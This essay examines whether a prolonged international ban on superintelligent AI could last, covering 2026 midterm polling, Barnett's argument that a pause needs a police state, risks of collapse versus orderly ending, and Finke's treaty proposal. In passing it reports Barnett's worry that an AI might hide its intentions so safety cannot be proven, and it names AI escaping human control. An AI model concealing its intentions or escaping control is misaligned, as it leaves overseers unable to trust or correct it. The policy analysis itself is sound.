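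The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how widespread worry about AI already is. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Before the vote, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In another survey, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

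Observers disagree about how many votes this changed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but many of them would probably have voted the same way anyway. Voters can also oppose a data centre because of its electricity use without wanting a permanent ban on superintelligence.

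These voters were living through a boom that owed much to investment in AI, and AI was still unpopular. But we can't infer from these elections how people would vote after thirty years of stagnation. The news article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most adults in the AP-NORC poll also called growing the economy highly important. During a boom, people can want both slower AI development and economic growth. Under a broad ban they would have to choose, and some of the 64% who now think AI is moving too fast might change their minds.

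Support could also fade because voters can't see what a successful ban prevents. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters in 2028 to judge politicians on whether they did anything about AI, and think new policies will have to affect how people feel day to day. They also expect the many kinds of Democrat who won to split over what to do. Truck drivers can see the effect of a policy that protects their jobs, but they can't see the effect of preventing a superintelligence that has never existed.

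Over a longer period, a ban would change who has money to spend on politics. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused campaign groups in the midterms, $27.9 million of it by groups that want lighter regulation. After thirty years of a broad ban, the companies behind that money would have shrunk or moved into other businesses. The ban would also have created supporters, such as the inspectors who enforce it and the professions it protects from competition.

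Leaving the ban would also get slower and more expensive as skills and factories decayed, so an elected leader who left would pay for it while a successor got the benefit. This would help the ban last only if the ban covered making advanced chips. If chip companies could keep improving their products for other customers, the chips needed to build AI would get cheaper every year, and leaving would get easier.

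Ageing could turn voters against a ban. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Under a long ban in a country with few births, old people would make up a growing share of the electorate. Bostrom adds that many old people want to spare their grandchildren the risk from superintelligence, while many young people want it to arrive in time to save their parents, and he guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

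Governments under strain might also tighten enforcement. A law against AI would give a government that fears unrest another reason to watch its people, along with control over who may own large computers. Officials might then want to keep the ban for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The loop would stabilize in this case too, but with a more repressive state.

### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

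Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a ban could not last more than a few decades without such a state. He compares AI to tax havens. Most governments would gain by abolishing them, but any country that sets low taxes attracts other countries' money, so the havens persist. A country would gain far more by breaking an AI ban, and Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within ten years.

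To match the combined output of the rest of the world within ten years, a country with a quarter of the world's output would have to grow by about 12% a year while everyone else stood still. A country with 1% would have to grow by about 58% a year. The comparison with tax havens also doesn't hold for small countries, since an island can become a tax haven by changing its laws but can't make its own AI chips.

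Barnett's stronger argument is that training powerful AI keeps getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would bring the price back down. He thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million when he wrote. The pause in the Sanders bill begins at ten times that many operations. Better methods lower the cost further, and they often come from small experiments and published ideas. To stop them, governments would have to police what researchers write to each other. To illustrate where this could lead, Barnett quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a neck device with cameras and microphones that officials monitor around the clock.

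The calculation assumes that the chip industry keeps improving at its pre-ban pace under a ban meant to hold it back. Capital and talent would probably move elsewhere, and progress in methods would slow. Only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production, so for some decades governments might need to monitor only factories and data centres, not personal laptops.

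One reader objected in the comments that people and governments would almost certainly rather give up a pause than accept totalitarianism. On this view, a ban that needed a police state would end, so Barnett's argument is a reason to expect the ban to fail rather than lead to tyranny. Barnett replied that totalitarian government is not far-fetched, because about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies.

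Those who think a ban could last argue that belief, more than force, preserves institutions, since even a police state needs officials who believe in it. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, yet lasted only about forty years. Suppose a ban has a 90% chance of persuading each new generation to keep it, and a generation lasts 25 years. The ban would then have a 66% chance of lasting a century, but only a 1.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need about a 98% chance of persuading each generation.

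### Permanent or short-lived

Barnett's essay also contains a tension over how long a ban would last. He argues that an indefinite pause would fail without a world government, but also that society might overshoot and never build advanced AI.

Barnett's claims that a ban would fail and that it could become permanent are compatible because they apply under different conditions. The ban fails if the world has no strong common authority, but it stays if there is one and people come to see a world without new technology as natural, as they may over the centuries. Bostrom makes a similar distinction. If one company delays its launch to take extra precautions, the delay ends when a competitor catches up, whereas a tightly enforced international prohibition has the greatest risk of becoming permanent because it leaves nowhere for development to continue.

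Barnett gives several reasons why a temporary ban might continue indefinitely. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, then made the closures part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. He doubts that developers could prove a new AI safe within decades if the law required it, because an AI might hide its intentions. Workers who feared for their jobs might also support a ban designed for safety.

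Bostrom adds that people may keep putting off a launch, each time planning to do it a little later. If the people in charge are always healthy and in no hurry, each new group may prefer to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it happening under an international body with broad discretion over timing.

Another way to take both worries seriously is to think in probabilities. Suppose a ban has the same chance of ending every year, and growth falls below 0.5% after 33 years, as it does in Jones's model if the number of researchers stays constant.

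| Chance each year that the ban ends | Chance that it lasts until growth is slow | Chance that it lasts a century | Average years of slow growth in the first century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85% | 61% | 48 |
| 1% | 72% | 37% | 35 |
| 2% | 51% | 13% | 19 |
| 5% | 18% | 1% | 4 |

A critic who puts the yearly chance of the ban collapsing at 1% can reasonably worry about both stagnation and collapse. The ban would more likely than not end within a century, but it would have a 37% chance of lasting longer. A critic who puts the yearly chance at 5% has to give up most of the complaint about stagnation, because such a ban would cause about four years of slow growth on average. Critics who count the full harm of both a permanent ban and a collapse are giving the two outcomes a combined probability of more than 100%.

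Both claims can also be true of one ban if they apply to different periods. Suppose a ban is certain to survive its first sixty years, after which the strain gives it a 5% chance of ending each year. It would last about eighty years on average, more than half of them with slow growth. The four-premise argument depends on this pattern. But people's disappointment may fade as they get used to slow growth, and the industry that could bring AI back may decay. The ban could then be less likely to end in its seventieth year than in its tenth.

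### An orderly end or a collapse

How a ban ends may matter more than when it ends. It could end in an orderly way, with states agreeing that AI has become safe enough, raising the limits together and keeping their inspectors in place. It could also collapse, with one state leaving and the others racing to catch up with it, perhaps after years of accusing each other of cheating.

A collapse of the ban could be more dangerous than the race it had prevented, because computing power and methods may have improved in the meantime. The first developer to ignore the limits could use all those improvements at once. The table shows how much further a fixed AI training budget would go when the ban ended, if the price of computing halved every two and a half years. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for computer vision tasks about every nine months. The last column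 assumes that a ban slowed this improvement in methods to a tenth of that pace.

| Length of the ban | Chips improve, methods do not | Both improve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 times | 6 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 40 times |
| 20 years | 256 times | 1,600 times |

If methods kept improving at their old pace, the figure would be about 400 after only five years. If the ban also stopped chips from improving, the figure would be much lower than any in the table. Bostrom warns that after such a jump, AI could advance far more suddenly than it would have without a ban, and that society would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. Barnett thinks the prospect of a jump could keep a ban going, because the longer governments waited, the more they would have to fear from lifting it.

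A ban would also have benefits that outlast its collapse, since safety researchers would have had more time, although Barnett expects each extra year to help less than the one before. Suppose that a race today carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use, and that an orderly restart after a ban would carry a 5% risk and a collapse into a race 25%. The ban then lowers the risk only if an orderly end is more likely than not. Only the 15% has any evidence behind it, but the example shows why a supporter of a ban should care about how it ends.

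Slow growth could matter even if its political effects are too weak to end a ban. If cheap chips made the limits unenforceable after forty years, governments would have to agree quickly on what to do next. That would be harder for leaders who had spent those decades fighting over shares of a fixed total income and saw other countries' gains as their own losses.

### Writing the end into the agreement

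States could plan for an orderly end to a ban when they sign it. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Most specify only how a dissatisfied member may leave, and several, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have unlimited duration.

A state whose economy has stagnated would have little legal basis for leaving a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows members to end a treaty if they all consent. It also allows a state to appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the members did not foresee. Economists and bloggers have been warning about slow growth under an AI ban, so a government could hardly claim that it was unforeseen. Some treaties allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests, but decades of weak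 growth would fit that wording badly too. A stagnating state might therefore stretch the rules, stop enforcing them or cheat.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. During that time, the members set up a new organisation to propose conditions for loosening the cap. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Once the members agree to the conditions and developers and governments meet them, the cap loosens. If the members can't agree after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

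A member could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a large AI data centre. The withdrawal clause is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement is about to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave the clause out.

Finke also considers simpler ways to end a ban. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the ban to lapse can spend its last year preparing to race. If the ban ended only on condition that no serious AI accidents occurred, someone who wanted it to continue would have a reason to cause one. If it ended only when a joint global AI project existed, a state essential to the project could keep the ban in force by staying out. Finke thinks conditions based on progress in safety would track the danger best, but nobody yet knows how to specify them.

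The five-year term largely answers the argument about slow growth. If the members never agree on conditions, the ban ends after seven years at most, far too soon to cause generations of stagnation. Because the parties have to act to keep the ban, the term also guards against the endless postponement Bostrom describes. But disagreement could end the ban before AI was any safer, and everyone who wanted to race would know the date.

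If the members agree on conditions for ending the ban, it continues until somebody meets them, which could take generations. The sooner a state expects the ban to end, the more willing it would be to stay in. Suppose life in a stagnant economy is worth 0.2 on the scale of the earlier model, an orderly end would be worth 1 to every state, and each year of waiting reduces that value by 3%. A state sure of winning a race would then stay in a permanent ban only if it thought catastrophe would be at least 4.3 times as bad as success would be good. That threshold falls to 3.2 times if the state expects an orderly end in fifty years, and to 1.4 times if it expects one in twenty. If it expects one in five years, it stays however little it fears catastrophe.

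An end fifty years away therefore does only a little to hold a ban together. Finke's plan to raise the cap in steps could do more, because each step would allow somewhat stronger AI and restore some growth long before the ban ended. The plan depends on safety research justifying each step. If that research produced nothing for fifty years, the cap would stay where it was, and a government tired of slow growth would be deciding whether to build an AI that nobody yet knew how to control.
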